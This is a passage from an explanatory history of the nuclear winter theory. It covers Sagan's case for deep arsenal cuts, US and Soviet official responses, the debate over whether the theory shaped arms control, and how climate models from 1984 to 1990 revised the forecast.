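Martin found further problems in the step from disaster to extinction. Ehrlich and colleagues mentioned extinction only in their summary and conclusion. They applied temperatures calculated for the middle of continents to the whole globe, and they listed many hazards without explaining how these would kill everyone. They also ignored ways of coping, such as eating grain instead of feeding it to animals. Martin offered as a counterexample Tasmania, a Southern Hemisphere island with a modest population, plenty of hydroelectric power and enough sheep to help people through a failed harvest. Sagan himself acknowledged that farming in Argentina, Australia and South Africa might survive at first if the south cooled only slightly.

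Sagan defended the extinction claim mainly by arguing that the hazards could reinforce one another. For instance, radiation could weaken people's immune systems while disease spread, and nobody had tested the combined effects of cold, darkness, radiation and toxic smoke, even in an aquarium. That is a good reason not to feel sure of survival, but it isn't evidence for extinction. He had much firmer grounds for predicting famine. Cooling of 12 to 15 °C would end wheat and maize production in the United States, even if farms and machinery were intact, and American cities held only about a week's supply of food.

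The difference mattered to Sagan because he counted the people who would never be born. He assumed a steady world population, an average lifetime of 100 years and another 10 million years for the species, which gives about 500 trillion future people. That is a million times the death toll of a war that killed 500 million. Anyone who counts this way would weigh a one-in-a-million chance of extinction as heavily as those 500 million deaths. Even the biologists' cautious wording could then justify drastic action. Sagan recognised that higher death tolls wouldn't move some policymakers, so he also addressed military strategy.

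### Sagan's case for deep cuts

Sagan began his argument in *Foreign Affairs* by estimating the threshold for nuclear winter at about 500 to 2,000 warheads of the kinds then in service. A few hundred explosions over cities might produce enough smoke to cause one. Attacks on missile silos would act mainly through dust and would take 2,000 to 3,000 high-yield explosions at the surface. He called the estimate very rough and advised governments to assume a threshold below 500.

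His next premise was that the two superpowers had far more weapons than this. By his count they held about 18,000 strategic warheads (those meant for targets in each other's homelands), 9 to 36 times the threshold. He calculated that the United States had passed the threshold around 1953 and the Soviet Union around 1966, long before anyone knew it might exist.

Sagan then argued that the climatic effects of a first strike would harm the attacker even if the victim never fired back. The United States had about 1,050 land-based missiles and the Soviet Union about 1,400, and each also had several dozen bomber bases, command posts and other targets. An attacker would need two or three warheads for each target, so a convincing first strike would take between 2,200 and 4,500. Winds would bring the nuclear winter to the attacker's own territory within about ten days, so Sagan called such a strike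 "tantamount to national suicide".

Sagan had already made this claim at the Washington conference, where the organisers had ruled out any discussion of policy. Nader asked him whether a successful first strike would be suicidal for the aggressor. According to Martin, Sagan first declined to discuss the matter at length, then answered with a hypothetical attack by "Nation A" on "Nation B". He said there was an "excellent chance" that A would have committed suicide by attacking B's forces, even if B did nothing. In the summary of the *Foreign Affairs* article, he wrote only that a major first strike "may be" suicidal.

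The weaker wording fits the evidence better. Many American silos stood among farmland and brush, which had less to burn than cities. The TTAPS simulations of attacks on only military targets used warheads of 1 to 10 Mt, while Sagan gave the typical yield as 0.5 Mt. Smaller warheads raise less dust, so a first strike with 2,200 of them would probably need to start large fires in cities or forests to cause severe cooling. Sagan expected such fires, particularly in Europe and Asia, where many targets lay near towns and woodland. The attacker would also risk retaliation. If a tenth of a 5,000-warhead arsenal survived and struck cities, those 500 warheads could cause severe cooling on their own.

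Sagan thought the existing arsenals would remain dangerous even if belief in nuclear winter deterred leaders from attacking. He listed computer malfunction, unauthorised acts, miscalculation and "madness in high office" among the ways a war could still start, and he did not think any safeguard could rule them out forever. Martin identifies this as a judgement that climate science cannot settle. Defenders of existing policy assumed that leaders would go on handling nuclear weapons as responsibly as they had since 1945.

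Sagan argued that deterrence would survive deep cuts. In the 1950s and 1960s, governments had publicly described arsenals of about 1,000 warheads as enough to destroy either superpower. He therefore proposed cutting arsenals by more than 90 per cent, which would leave enough weapons to deter an attack but too few to cause nuclear winter. The diplomat George Kennan had proposed halving arsenals immediately and eventually cutting them by more than 84 per cent. Sagan estimated that Kennan's approach could bring the world below the threshold for nuclear winter by 2000. He estimated that a rival plan called "build-down", which would let each side modernise its missiles if it retired more warheads than it added, would take until about 2020.

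### How sharp is the threshold?

Sagan thought that a war could put more and more smoke and dust into the air "with only minor effects" until it crossed the threshold, after which the harm would rise quickly. But in the light equation, sunlight falls smoothly as smoke increases, with no sudden jump. Crops also fail in some places before others. Sagan noted that cooling of only 1 °C would nearly eliminate wheat growing in Canada, while it would take far more cooling to do the same in the United States. A war well below his threshold could therefore cause severe food shortages in some places.

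Martin suspected that TTAPS's choice of scenarios made the climate look less sensitive to the details of a war than it was, because the wars differed greatly in size but produced broadly similar amounts of smoke. Scenarios with a wider range of smoke would have shown readers how strongly the result depended on targeting.

The climate modellers Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, who had done important early work on the subject, rejected the idea of a sharp threshold in *Nuclear winter reappraised* (1986). They argued that the damage would increase gradually with the amount of smoke and depend on the season, so no particular number of warheads separated safety from catastrophe. By then they thought "nuclear autumn" described the likely effects better. But Martin notes that they denied this meant rejecting the basic points made about nuclear winter.

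If they were right, Sagan could no longer promise that below a certain number of warheads "at least the worst could not happen", but modest cuts would be more worthwhile. With a sharp threshold, cutting from 18,000 warheads to 9,000 does little to limit the climatic harm from an all-out war, which is why Sagan found build-down too slow. If the harm grows gradually, each cut that spares additional cities should reduce it, though only slightly while the smoke is still thick enough to block most of the light.

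A threshold could also create new dangers. A government might launch an attack just small enough to avoid nuclear winter, hoping the victim would not dare to retaliate and cross the threshold. Sagan replied that such an attack would leave much of a superpower's arsenal intact and provoke retaliation. He was less confident about Britain, France and China, because an attacker might destroy their fixed weapons without crossing the threshold, though he thought the British and French missile submarines would make an attack unlikely. He also acknowledged that smaller powers might build 500 to 2,000 warheads to be taken seriously.

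### Targets, burrowing warheads and missile defence

Sagan measured the danger by the number of warheads, but his own estimates depended more on where they exploded. A few hundred used over cities could have the same effect as thousands used against silos. *Reason* magazine drew the opposite policy from Sagan's, arguing that if burning cities caused most of the harm, the superpowers should aim at military targets and replace older weapons with more precise ones. It said a nuclear freeze would be the worst response because it would preserve the old Soviet weapons most likely to damage the atmosphere.

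Sagan had considered a treaty against targeting cities but doubted that anyone could verify it. Inspectors might check a missile's target coordinates, but its owners could change them an hour later. Counting warheads was easier than verifying where their owners intended to aim them. Many military targets were also in or near cities, as were the factories that planners wanted to hit. He still thought that an unverifiable promise to spare cities "might have some merit".

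Sagan found burrowing warheads harder to argue against because he accepted much of the physics. A 1-kiloton explosion two or three metres underground would dig a crater about 60 metres across, enough to destroy a hardened silo if the missile was accurate. It would start few fires and raise little dust into the stratosphere. Sagan conceded that several thousand such explosions might not cause nuclear winter. He objected on strategic grounds, because a weapon that could disarm an opponent without harming the attacker's climate would be ideal for a first strike. It would remove the restraint that he hoped the discovery of nuclear winter would create. Switching to burrowing warheads would also take years, during which both sides would have the new weapons as well as the old. He could accept them more readily after deep cuts in arsenals, but by then the cuts would have removed most of the danger.

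The risk that a nuclear attack would harm the attacker also weakened threats that the United States wanted its opponents to believe. NATO relied on the possibility that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend Western Europe. *Some policy implications of nuclear winter* (Gertler, 1985), a paper for the research organisation RAND, pointed out that a new reason not to use those weapons gave the allies another reason to doubt the American commitment. Sagan thought that apocalyptic threats undermine deterrence when nobody believes them and make catastrophe more likely when people do.

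Reagan had proposed a defence against ballistic missiles in March 1983, and *Reason* argued that nuclear winter made such a defence more urgent, since even an imperfect shield would save cities from burning. Sagan replied that too many warheads would still get through. Optimistic experts expected 5 to 30 per cent of attacking missiles to do so. If both sides fired all 18,000 strategic warheads, that would be 900 to 5,400, and even 900 was within his threshold range. This reply depends on there being a threshold. If the harm grows gradually with the smoke, a defence that stops most of the warheads could prevent a good deal of it. Sagan also objected that an opponent facing such a defence would probably build more warheads to overcome it, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

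## How the warning reached Washington and Moscow

Sagan wanted both superpowers to change their nuclear policies. Officials in Washington and Moscow took the theory seriously enough to study it, but both governments then said it supported their existing policies. People still disagree about whether it influenced the arms reductions of the late 1980s.

### What a weapons laboratory had already found

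American government scientists had calculated similar effects before the public heard of nuclear winter. On 15 August 1983, eleven weeks before Sagan's *Parade* article, a team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, finished an internal study of a war with 6,300 warheads totalling 5,300 Mt. According to Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024), the team calculated that fires would burn 13,000 Tg of fuel, nearly twice as much as in the TTAPS baseline. The smoke could block at least 90 per cent of the sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere. Land there might cool by 5 to 10 °C on average, and by up to 30 °C in the middle of continents.

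This check was only partly independent, because a draft of the TTAPS paper had been circulating since March and the Livermore team also had to guess how much smoke the fires would produce. But a weapons laboratory had no obvious reason to exaggerate the theory. Edward Teller, the laboratory's founder and a leading advocate of missile defence, looked for ways to weaken the finding and still wrote that the possibility of nuclear winter "has not been excluded".

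The Pentagon first responded by funding research. In 1983 its Defense Nuclear Agency, which studied the effects of nuclear weapons, agreed to fund the National Academy of Sciences study that Sagan cited before it was finished. A chart from an agency briefing in February 1984, which the National Security Archive (2022) published, includes the phrase "atmospheric trauma" for what smoke could cause. That month Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, asked for a research plan covering several departments.

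### Congress demands a report

Congress had held a hearing in September 1982 in response to Crutzen and Birks, and its interest grew after the 1983 announcement. Timothy Wirth, a Democratic representative from Colorado, became one of the theory's most active supporters in Congress. In May 1984 he invited colleagues to hear Sagan and Teller discuss it, then proposed an amendment on the subject to the annual defence bill. In a March 1985 television clip included in a Retro Report film, he drew the same lesson as Sagan: "we shouldn't build more, but we should build less".

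Scouras and colleagues record that Sagan, other nuclear winter researchers and scientists who disagreed with them testified to Congress several times in 1984 and again in March 1985. The Senate held two more days of hearings that October. In the defence authorisation act for 1985, Congress required the secretary of defense to submit a public report by 1 March 1985 assessing the science and its implications for targeting, weapons purchases, arms control and civil defence. The report also had to explain how the Pentagon would act on those implications, and how the Soviet Union was studying and using the findings. The hearings did not lead Congress to order cuts in nuclear weapons.

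### How Weinberger accepted the theory and kept the policy

The secretary of defense, Caspar Weinberger, answered with a 17-page report, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger, 1985). He accepted the basic mechanism of nuclear winter and wrote that there was "fairly general agreement" that a major nuclear attack could set it off, but he did not accept any particular estimate of its size. The Pentagon could not say whether a war would bring months of freezing temperatures or a much milder disturbance. Weinberger quoted an advisory panel's view that the evidence did not exclude the mildest outcome, with no long-term effect at all, any more than it excluded the worst.

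To show how large the uncertainty was, he cited Small and Bush's study of fires around 3,500 hypothetical rural targets. They had calculated over 30 times less smoke in July than TTAPS assumed, and almost 300 times less in January. But those ratios apply only to fires outside cities, and most of the smoke in the TTAPS baseline came from cities.

Weinberger then argued that the theory supported existing policy. He said the possibility of severe climatic effects could "only strengthen the basic imperative" of preventing nuclear war. In his view, American deterrence had prevented one for more than three decades, so the United States had to keep its deterrent strong, and Reagan's programme of new missiles, bombers and submarines was meant to do that. Weinberger refused to rely on fear of nuclear winter to restrain Moscow, because nobody could be confident that Soviet leaders expected every attack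 they might consider to cause it.

He was right about that last point, because Sagan's claim that a first strike would be suicidal can deter only leaders who believe it. But the rest of Weinberger's argument would have led to the same policy whatever the scientists had found, since he had no reason to change course if the effects were mild and another reason to maintain deterrence if they were severe. He came close to admitting this in his preface, where he recalled that officials had assessed other global effects of nuclear war before and had concluded each time that the basic policy would remain sound even if the effect were very severe.

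Sagan had also asked what would happen if deterrence failed. Weinberger replied that American weapons were already becoming less destructive. Over about 20 years the United States had cut its number of warheads by some 30 per cent and their total yield by nearly three-quarters. More accurate weapons could destroy their targets with smaller explosions, and options for limited strikes might keep a war from growing. But total yield does not reliably predict how much smoke a war would produce, as the 100 Mt scenario had shown, and the number of burning cities would also depend on what the Soviet Union attacked.

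Weinberger added that American strategy did not target civilian populations. The General Accounting Office pointed out in *Nuclear Winter* (1986) that the Pentagon had not said how often its plans would strike military or industrial sites inside cities.

He also treated the uncertainty inconsistently. He thought the science was too immature to justify new measures against nuclear winter, such as adopting burrowing warheads. But he wrote that the mere possibility of severe effects "adds urgency" to weapons programmes the administration already wanted.

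### Reagan and the missile shield

Reagan had already discussed the theory publicly in a *New York Times* interview on 11 February 1985, which Robock and colleagues quote at length. He said that many reputable scientists thought a nuclear war might have no winner, because "we would wipe out the earth as we know it". He called nuclear winter "possible", recalling the nineteenth-century "year in which there was no summer", when a volcanic eruption brought snow in July, and wondering what a whole nuclear exchange would do.

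The interview shows that Reagan knew of the theory and thought it might be right, but he did not draw Sagan's conclusion from it. Scouras and colleagues note that he used nuclear winter to justify the Strategic Defense Initiative, his missile defence plan. He had announced the plan seven months before the *Parade* article, so nuclear winter cannot have been his original reason for it.

Weinberger claimed in his report that even a single layer of defences might do more to limit the climatic effects than any cuts the Soviet Union was likely to accept in the near future. He assumed that a system still in research would work. He also left out bombers and cruise missiles, which could still set cities on fire even if the defence against ballistic missiles worked.

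Critics expected Moscow to respond to such a defence by building more missiles. Weinberger replied that American vulnerability had not encouraged restraint, since the Soviet Union had quadrupled its weapons after the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty left the United States open to missile attack. That is evidence that vulnerability doesn't guarantee restraint, but it doesn't show how Moscow would have reacted to a working defence.

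### What Congress's auditors found in the Pentagon

Weinberger's report did not satisfy Congress, which required another by 1 March 1986. Congress also recommended that the president propose a joint study of nuclear winter to the Soviet Union, with Britain, France and China joining later. Meanwhile the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, interviewed officials and scientists about what had changed.

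The auditors found that defence officials knew a good deal about nuclear winter but had no plans to act on it. An official on the Joint Chiefs of Staff's planning staff told the auditors that the military had issued no new policy guidance and planned none. When planners assessed the consequences of a nuclear strike on a target, they counted only the damage from the immediate blast. By this account, they left out the fires and any climatic effects of the smoke.

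The Pentagon had two preliminary studies of the policy implications, one by a contractor and one by the Air Force's Air University, and regarded neither as a basis for action. In September 1985 a Los Angeles Times article, *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*, described a study for the Pentagon that cast doubt on whether civil defence plans could cope with the long-term effects. A spokesman for the federal emergency agency acknowledged that the agency "has not gone into the long-range implications".

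One official in the White House science office expected assessments of nuclear winter policy to be four to six years away. The office also objected that the auditors gave the theory too much credibility simply by discussing its policy implications. The auditors disagreed and kept the discussion, but they recommended no change in policy.

The General Accounting Office estimated that research spending rose from about $3.5 million in fiscal year 1985 to $5.5 million in 1986, when a programme run jointly by several agencies began. The scientists who drafted the programme had offered options of up to $14 million for 1986. Observing one large fire from the air could cost between $400,000 and $1 million, so the extra $2 million could pay for only a few. The 1986 programme also included no research on crops or ecosystems, although most of the predicted deaths would have resulted from damage to them.

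### The Soviet model

The Soviet researchers Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, who had reported their results to the Washington conference by satellite, used a general circulation model, which computes winds, temperature and rain over the globe in three dimensions. It could therefore include the winds and ocean heat missing from the TTAPS model, which represented only a column of air.

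The model was very coarse. It divided the atmosphere into 720 boxes, arranged in two layers, each box covering 12 degrees of latitude by 15 degrees of longitude. In the middle latitudes a box measured roughly 1,300 by 1,200 kilometres, about six times the area of Colorado, the typical cell size in the American models of 1986. The ocean was a single well-mixed layer that could store and release heat. The model had no seasons, because it always used the year's average sunlight.

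Aleksandrov and Stenchikov put 150 Tg of smoke, about what a third of the superpowers' arsenals might produce, into the model atmosphere and ran one 400-day simulation. Robock and colleagues report that land temperatures fell far below freezing even though the model included the ocean. The smoke also changed the winds, and the new circulation carried it around the globe.

Weinberger denied that this work independently confirmed nuclear winter. He called the model, which came from the United States, "borrowed" and "obsolete", and complained that Soviet scientists had taken their smoke estimates from the worst cases in other studies. He had a good point about the smoke, because the simulation took the 150 Tg as given.

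His objection to the model was weaker, because a borrowed model can still be used to study a new question. This one indicated that oceans and winds would not keep the continents from freezing if that much smoke were aloft. Michael MacCracken of Livermore found much the same with a similar model. Their agreement makes a simple programming mistake less likely, but two similar models may share faults. The Soviet model, for instance, had only two layers, so it could barely represent the height of the smoke, and how long smoke stays in the air depends on its height.

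### What Soviet leaders said and what they believed

The Soviet government officially held that scientists had adequately proved nuclear winter and that it would be disastrous for all humanity. Soviet officials cited the theory against the American idea that a nuclear war could be kept limited. Leon Gouré, an American political scientist who studied Soviet strategy, told Congress that the only policy conclusion drawn from the theory in Soviet sources was that war had to be prevented, and that the United States should therefore accept all Soviet arms control proposals. He saw no public sign that the theory had affected Soviet military doctrine or civil defence.

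Weinberger added that Soviet scientists exaggerated in their presentations, admitted it in private and then repeated the claims. They had also ignored an American request for data from Soviet nuclear tests before 1963 and from large fires. Such data might have reduced the uncertainty about dust and smoke, so withholding it suggests that Moscow valued the warning more than the research. But Weinberger was defending his policies against that warning, and he gave no names or dates for the private admissions.

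American intelligence analysts reached a similar view of Soviet motives in December 1984. In a CIA assessment, since declassified in part, they wrote that Moscow was using nuclear winter for political purposes abroad. They drew on scientists, diplomats, foreign news reports and a Soviet scientist who had recently defected. According to the assessment's opening note, reproduced on The Black Vault's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter, December 1984*, the analysts did not judge whether the theory was correct. They also wrote that the "private, personal perceptions" of Soviet leaders were unknown. Leaders can use a warning as propaganda and also believe it, so the assessment doesn't settle whether the theory worried them. It also predates Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in March 1985.

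While the Soviet state publicised the danger of nuclear war, it punished citizens who campaigned against nuclear weapons independently. In June 1982 a few people in Moscow founded the Group to Establish Trust between the USSR and the USA, which appealed to both governments. That summer the authorities confined one founder, the artist Sergei Batovrin, to a psychiatric hospital. In 1985 a court sent another member, the physician Vladimir Brodsky, to a labour camp. That year the Nobel Peace Prize went to an international doctors' movement against nuclear war whose Soviet co-president, Yevgeny Chazov, was a senior health official.

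The Soviet authorities were punishing independent organising. This doesn't affect whether smoke would cool the Earth, but it gave the government a political advantage, because it could cite nuclear winter as an argument against American weapons without allowing a free campaign at home to make the same argument against Soviet ones.

### Aleksandrov's disappearance and the KGB story

Aleksandrov vanished in Madrid at the end of March 1985, after travelling to Spain for a conference. His fate remains unknown. People have speculated that Soviet agents killed him, American agents abducted him or he defected, but no public evidence establishes any of these. The case for nuclear winter doesn't depend on what happened to him, because American researchers had obtained similar results.

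Much later, Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who had defected to the United States, claimed in the journalist Pete Earley's book *Comrade J* that the KGB, the Soviet security service, invented nuclear winter to turn Western opinion against the Pershing II missiles. His claim conflicts with the documented origins of the theory. Crutzen and Birks began studying smoke because of a calculation about smog, and TTAPS began studying it after years of work on dust. Researchers at Livermore then used their own scenario and also found severe cooling.

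American officials complained at the time that Soviet scientists had contributed too little. Weinberger wrote that Moscow's response had been to "mirror back to us our own technical analysis". His department's accusation that Soviet scientists were copying American work counts against the claim that the KGB created the theory. The evidence does support the smaller claim that the Soviet government promoted the theory once Western scientists had published it.

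### Did the theory change policy?

Robock and colleagues believe that the theory of nuclear winter helped end the arms race, and they are proud of their part in it. Their main evidence is Gorbachev's statement in 2000 that Russian and American models had shown how destructive a nuclear winter would be. He called this knowledge "a great stimulus to us, to people of honor and morality". In the Retro Report film, the physicist Frank von Hippel, a former chairman of the Federation of American Scientists, also cites Gorbachev as saying that the theory increased his concern.

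Scouras and colleagues find "no definitive evidence" that nuclear winter had a significant effect on arms reductions. The historian Paul Rubinson, whom they cite, argues that the theory influenced the American debate over nuclear weapons and found an audience on both sides of the Iron Curtain. The two claims are compatible, because a theory can influence a debate without leading to arms reductions.

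Within 18 months of the announcement, an American president, his defence secretary, members of Congress and Soviet officials were all talking about nuclear winter, but they made it fit what they already wanted. Martin found the same pattern elsewhere. The Australian government argued that since a nuclear winter would affect everyone, Australia would gain nothing by closing American military bases on its territory. Some poorer countries used the theory to support a demand they had been making since the 1960s, that the nuclear powers disarm.

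Because of the theory, research money also went to a question that governments had neglected. The sums were small for a possible threat to the world's food supply, but without the theory there would have been little reason to spend them. Officials remained interested after the first publicity faded. In 1988 a study by several American agencies projected "severe disruption" of food production, processing and distribution, according to the National Security Archive.

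Evidence for a change in military doctrine is much harder to find. The auditors saw none in the Pentagon in 1986, and Gouré saw none in Soviet publications. Scouras and colleagues reviewed the literature decades later and could not tell whether nuclear winter had led either government to change its nuclear policy or strategy. War plans are secret, so a later change may have escaped notice, but that possibility alone does not support a claim of influence.

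In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating their countries' intermediate-range missiles, and by 2023 the world's nuclear arsenal was less than a sixth of its Cold War size. Robock and colleagues argue that the collapse of the Soviet Union cannot explain the end of the arms race, since it came afterwards, in 1991. But that rules out only one alternative explanation. Gorbachev also wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West, and the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 gave him direct experience of a radioactive disaster.

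The main American proposals predated the theory. In 1981 the Reagan administration offered to eliminate intermediate-range missiles. In 1982 it proposed limiting each superpower to 5,000 warheads on long-range ballistic missiles, for a combined total of 10,000, five times the upper end of Sagan's threshold range. The General Accounting Office found little evidence that nuclear winter had helped restart arms talks in 1985.

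Influence on Gorbachev is more plausible, because Soviet positions changed a great deal after he took office. Martin wrote in 1988, while the changes were under way, that Soviet nuclear winter scientists close to Gorbachev seemed to have used the theory to influence disarmament proposals. These scientists could have brought the theory into Soviet decisions. Gorbachev's statement is direct testimony about his motives, but he made it more than a decade later and did not connect the theory to a particular decision. Records of Soviet leaders discussing nuclear winter while choosing a negotiating position would be much stronger evidence, but Robock and colleagues cite none.

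They also credit awareness of nuclear winter with keeping countries from using nuclear weapons in war since the theory appeared. Fear of nuclear winter may have made leaders more cautious, but no country had used nuclear weapons in war during the 38 years between the bombing of Nagasaki and Sagan's article either.

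## What better models did to the forecast, 1984 to 1990

While officials fitted nuclear winter to policies they already had, climate modellers were recalculating it. TTAPS had calculated that its baseline war would cool land in the middle of continents by roughly 35 °C, to about −20 °C. By the early 1990s, estimates of the average cooling over land ranged from 10 to 20 °C. Better physics and smaller smoke estimates both lowered the figure, but modellers also found ways the cooling could last longer than TTAPS had estimated.

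Most of the new work used general circulation models. Curt Covey, Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), published their first simulation in March 1984. That year Alan Robock used a simpler model to simulate several years of climate. Robert Malone's group at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory published its results in 1985 and 1986. Thompson and Schneider revised the NCAR results in 1986, and TTAPS reviewed the field in 1990.

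| Study | Model | Smoke | Season | Cooling of land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covey and colleagues, 1984 | Three-dimensional, smoke fixed in place | Optical depth of 3 | July, April, January | 25, 18 and 4 °C |
| Robock, 1984 | Energy balance, with an ocean | TTAPS scenarios | All year | Prolonged by snow and ice |
| Thompson, 1985 | Three-dimensional, moving smoke, no rainout | 180 Tg | July | 23 °C |
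| Malone and colleagues, 1986 | Three-dimensional, moving smoke, rainout | 170 Tg | July | 20 °C |
| Thompson and Schneider, 1986 | As above, plus infrared effects, clumping and dust | Several amounts | July | Much less for the same smoke |
| TTAPS, 1990 | Review of newer models | Various | Various | About 10 to 20 °C |

The figures for 1984 to 1986 come from *An Assessment of Global Atmospheric Effects of a Major Nuclear Conflict* (Muench, Banta and colleagues, 1988), a review for the US Air Force. They are approximate averages for land between 30 and 60 degrees north within about two weeks of the war.

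### Oceans and seasons

Covey and colleagues modelled a fixed, uniform band of smoke between 30 and 60 degrees north, from 1 to 11 kilometres up, that let through only 5 per cent of sunlight from directly overhead. Ten days into the July simulation, temperatures were below freezing over most of North America and Asia north of 30 degrees. Western Europe and the western United States cooled much less, because the model included an ocean and winds. The winds carried air warmed by the sea well inland above the surface, and turbulence mixed some of its heat down to the ground.

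The size of the ocean's moderating effect was uncertain. When another group set up an Oregon State University model to imitate the NCAR calculation, the simulated land cooled by about 7 °C more. They traced most of the difference to the NCAR model's stronger downward mixing of heat, which had already worried Covey's group.

The season affected the cooling more than the ocean did. Land cooled by 25 °C in July but only 4 °C in January. The TTAPS model could not show this contrast because it used average sunlight for the whole year.

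Covey's July result did little to rebut TTAPS, whose own correction for ocean heat had already reduced its inland cooling to about 25 °C, the same as Covey's figure. Covey's figure averaged in coasts, which cool less than the interior, but its smoke band was thicker than the TTAPS layer.

### Smoke that lifts itself

In 1985 Thompson used a model in which winds carried the smoke. He put 180 Tg of it over the industrial regions of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, up to a height of 7 kilometres. Within ten days it had spread over nearly everywhere north of 10 degrees, though it was ten times thicker in some places than in others. The land still cooled by 23 °C, so the patchiness reduced the cooling much less than one might have expected.

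Thompson also varied the amount of smoke. Cutting it to a third, or 60 Tg, still cooled the land by 14 °C, about three-fifths of the original cooling. Tripling it to 540 Tg increased the cooling by only 3 °C, to 26 °C.

His model could not remove smoke once it was aloft. The Los Alamos group added rainout to its own version of the NCAR model and more than doubled the number of layers. They first tested it on particles whose behaviour they knew. Simulated volcanic particles stayed in a thin layer just above the tropopause, the boundary between the troposphere and the stratosphere, as real ones do. Pale particles lower down washed out at about the observed rate.

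In the July simulation with 170 Tg of soot, rain removed 40 per cent in the first six days, but 36 per cent was still in the air on day 40, and by then less than 1 per cent of the remainder was disappearing each day. Sunlight had heated the smoke and made it rise. The air over the Arctic was about 100 °C warmer than normal at an altitude of about 15 kilometres. This hot layer created a new tropopause 5 to 7 kilometres below the old one. Most of the remaining soot was above the new tropopause, where the air was too dry for rain to form. As a check, the group ran the model with an equal mass of particles that did not absorb sunlight. Few of these stayed in the air, and most of those that did were below 5 kilometres.

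The more smoke there was, the better it was shielded from rain and the longer it stayed in the air. The group calculated a residence time, the time the smoke would take to fall to about 37 per cent of its starting amount at the current rate of loss. In July it was 17 days for 5 Tg, 105 days for 60 Tg and 180 days for 170 Tg. In January, when the sun was weaker, it was only 45 days for 170 Tg. An error in the smoke estimate would so change how long the cooling lasted as well as how deep it was.

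These times are extrapolations. Robock and colleagues point out that the model's atmosphere ended at 32 kilometres and that the group could run the model for only 40 days, so it could not simulate the smoke over the months the smoke was supposed to last.

### Rain over the fires

All of these simulations started with smoke already spread over hundreds of kilometres. They could not calculate how much smoke rain would remove in the first hours, because each cell of the NCAR model was about 500 kilometres wide. Researchers at Colorado State University used a thunderstorm model to simulate one burning city in Denver's June weather. The plume carried 44 per cent of its soot above the tropopause, and rain removed a few per cent at most. Muench and colleagues report five similar simulations at their own laboratory, and in most of them rain removed less than 5 per cent. But the height the plume reached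 depended heavily on the weather, and plumes would usually rise several kilometres less in autumn and winter.

A British Meteorological Office group simulated a column of smoke 150 kilometres across, a scale between a single fire and the globe, on a calm June day. Within 12 hours the sun-warmed smoke had drawn up enough moist air to form clouds that could produce rain. Such rain might prevent a nuclear winter by washing soot out of the air, but the model did not calculate whether it would do so.

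### Snow and ice

Robock's energy-balance model tracked the heat that the surface gained and lost but did not compute winds, so it needed little enough computing to simulate several years. He kept the short smoke lifetime that TTAPS had assumed, but the cooling still outlasted the smoke because snow and sea ice spread while the surface was dark, then reflected sunlight once it returned. Robock and colleagues note that general circulation models with an ocean layer reproduced this in 1988 and 1991.

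Crutzen and two colleagues used a one-dimensional model to estimate how much dirty snow would slow the return of warmth on land. In the model, 140 Tg of smoke cooled the middle of a continent by about 40 °C. Temperatures recovered 90 per cent of the drop in about 45 days if the ground kept its normal brightness, and in about 90 days if frozen ground turned to dirty snow that reflected half the sunlight.

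### What the National Research Council would and would not say

In 1985 the National Research Council published *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange*, the National Academy of Sciences study that the Pentagon had requested in early 1983. George Carrier of Harvard chaired the committee of 18, which included Turco and Toon from TTAPS, Crutzen's co-author Birks, and two retired vice admirals. The committee thanked Covey, Schneider, Thompson and Malone, among others, for contributions. Muench and colleagues warn that the big assessments of these years were not independent, because they drew on many of the same experts.

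A copy of the committee's summary survives in *The Prepared Release Statement from the NAS Study*, which Knox (1984) sent to colleagues at Livermore. The members assumed a war that used 6,500 megatons, half the world's arsenal, and chose values for the physical quantities from the middle of the plausible range. They believed the war could have severe, lasting effects on the climate, but wrote that they could not subscribe "with confidence" to any specific number calculated from existing knowledge.

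Some reviewers of the draft wanted the committee to say only that nobody could yet calculate the effects, because they feared that readers would misinterpret any figure, however carefully qualified. The committee published numbers anyway, arguing that with so much at stake it might be unwise to wait for a strong scientific case, and that people might take a report without conclusions as a refutation. Working through the numbers also forced the members to consider every factor and helped them see which mattered most.

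The scientists separated two kinds of uncertainty. Research could narrow the doubts about smoke, rain and soot, but it could not settle the number of weapons, the targets or the season, because people might decide those long after the forecast.

This was a more useful way to handle ignorance than Weinberger's, which treated every outcome as equally open. Still, Knox, who worked on global effects at Livermore, thought the summary played down the uncertainty about emissions from forest and city fires. He suspected this uncertainty was larger than the uncertainty about what happened to the smoke soon afterwards. The committee had assumed that half the smoke from city fires would rain out at once, though it admitted there was little evidence that so much would be removed.

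### Why SCOPE turned from cold to food

In September 1982 the International Council of Scientific Unions, a federation of national academies and scientific societies, asked for a statement for the whole world that was "unemotional, non-political and readily understandable". SCOPE took on the job. Some 350 scientists helped over three years, and the work filled two volumes, one on the atmosphere and one on ecosystems and farming.

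SCOPE's *Physical and Atmospheric Effects* used a "middle ground" that its contributors thought reasonably likely to include the truth, rather than a minimum or worst case. They considered a war of about 6,000 Mt and estimated that 50 to 150 Tg of smoke would remain after the first rain, including about 30 Tg of soot. That much soot over the northern mid-latitudes would block at least 90 per cent of the sunlight. They assumed that rain would remove 30 to 50 per cent of the smoke on the first day, and called this assumption "a major uncertainty in all current assessments".

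For a war between spring and early autumn, they expected land under dense patches of smoke to cool by 20 to 40 °C within days. Average summer temperatures in the northern mid-latitudes could then fall to autumn or early winter levels for weeks. After a winter war, conditions in many places might be no worse than a severe winter, though they would extend over a large part of the hemisphere at once. A large smoke injection could also almost eliminate the Asian and African monsoons, which depend on land heating up faster than the sea.

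The second volume covered how much of this humans could survive, which depended more on harvests than on frost. According to Muench and colleagues' summary, a couple of summer months only 2 to 4 °C colder than normal could starve perhaps a billion people if there was also less sunlight and rain and transport was disrupted. The contributors examined food supplies, including reserves, in 15 representative countries.

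This changed which scientific disagreements mattered. Whether July would be 10 or 25 °C colder matters a great deal if the danger is that people and plants will freeze, but if a drop of 3 °C can ruin a harvest, either would be disastrous for farming in the north. The threat to food also extended to countries that no missile would hit, since a war between the United States and the Soviet Union could leave farmers in India without a monsoon.

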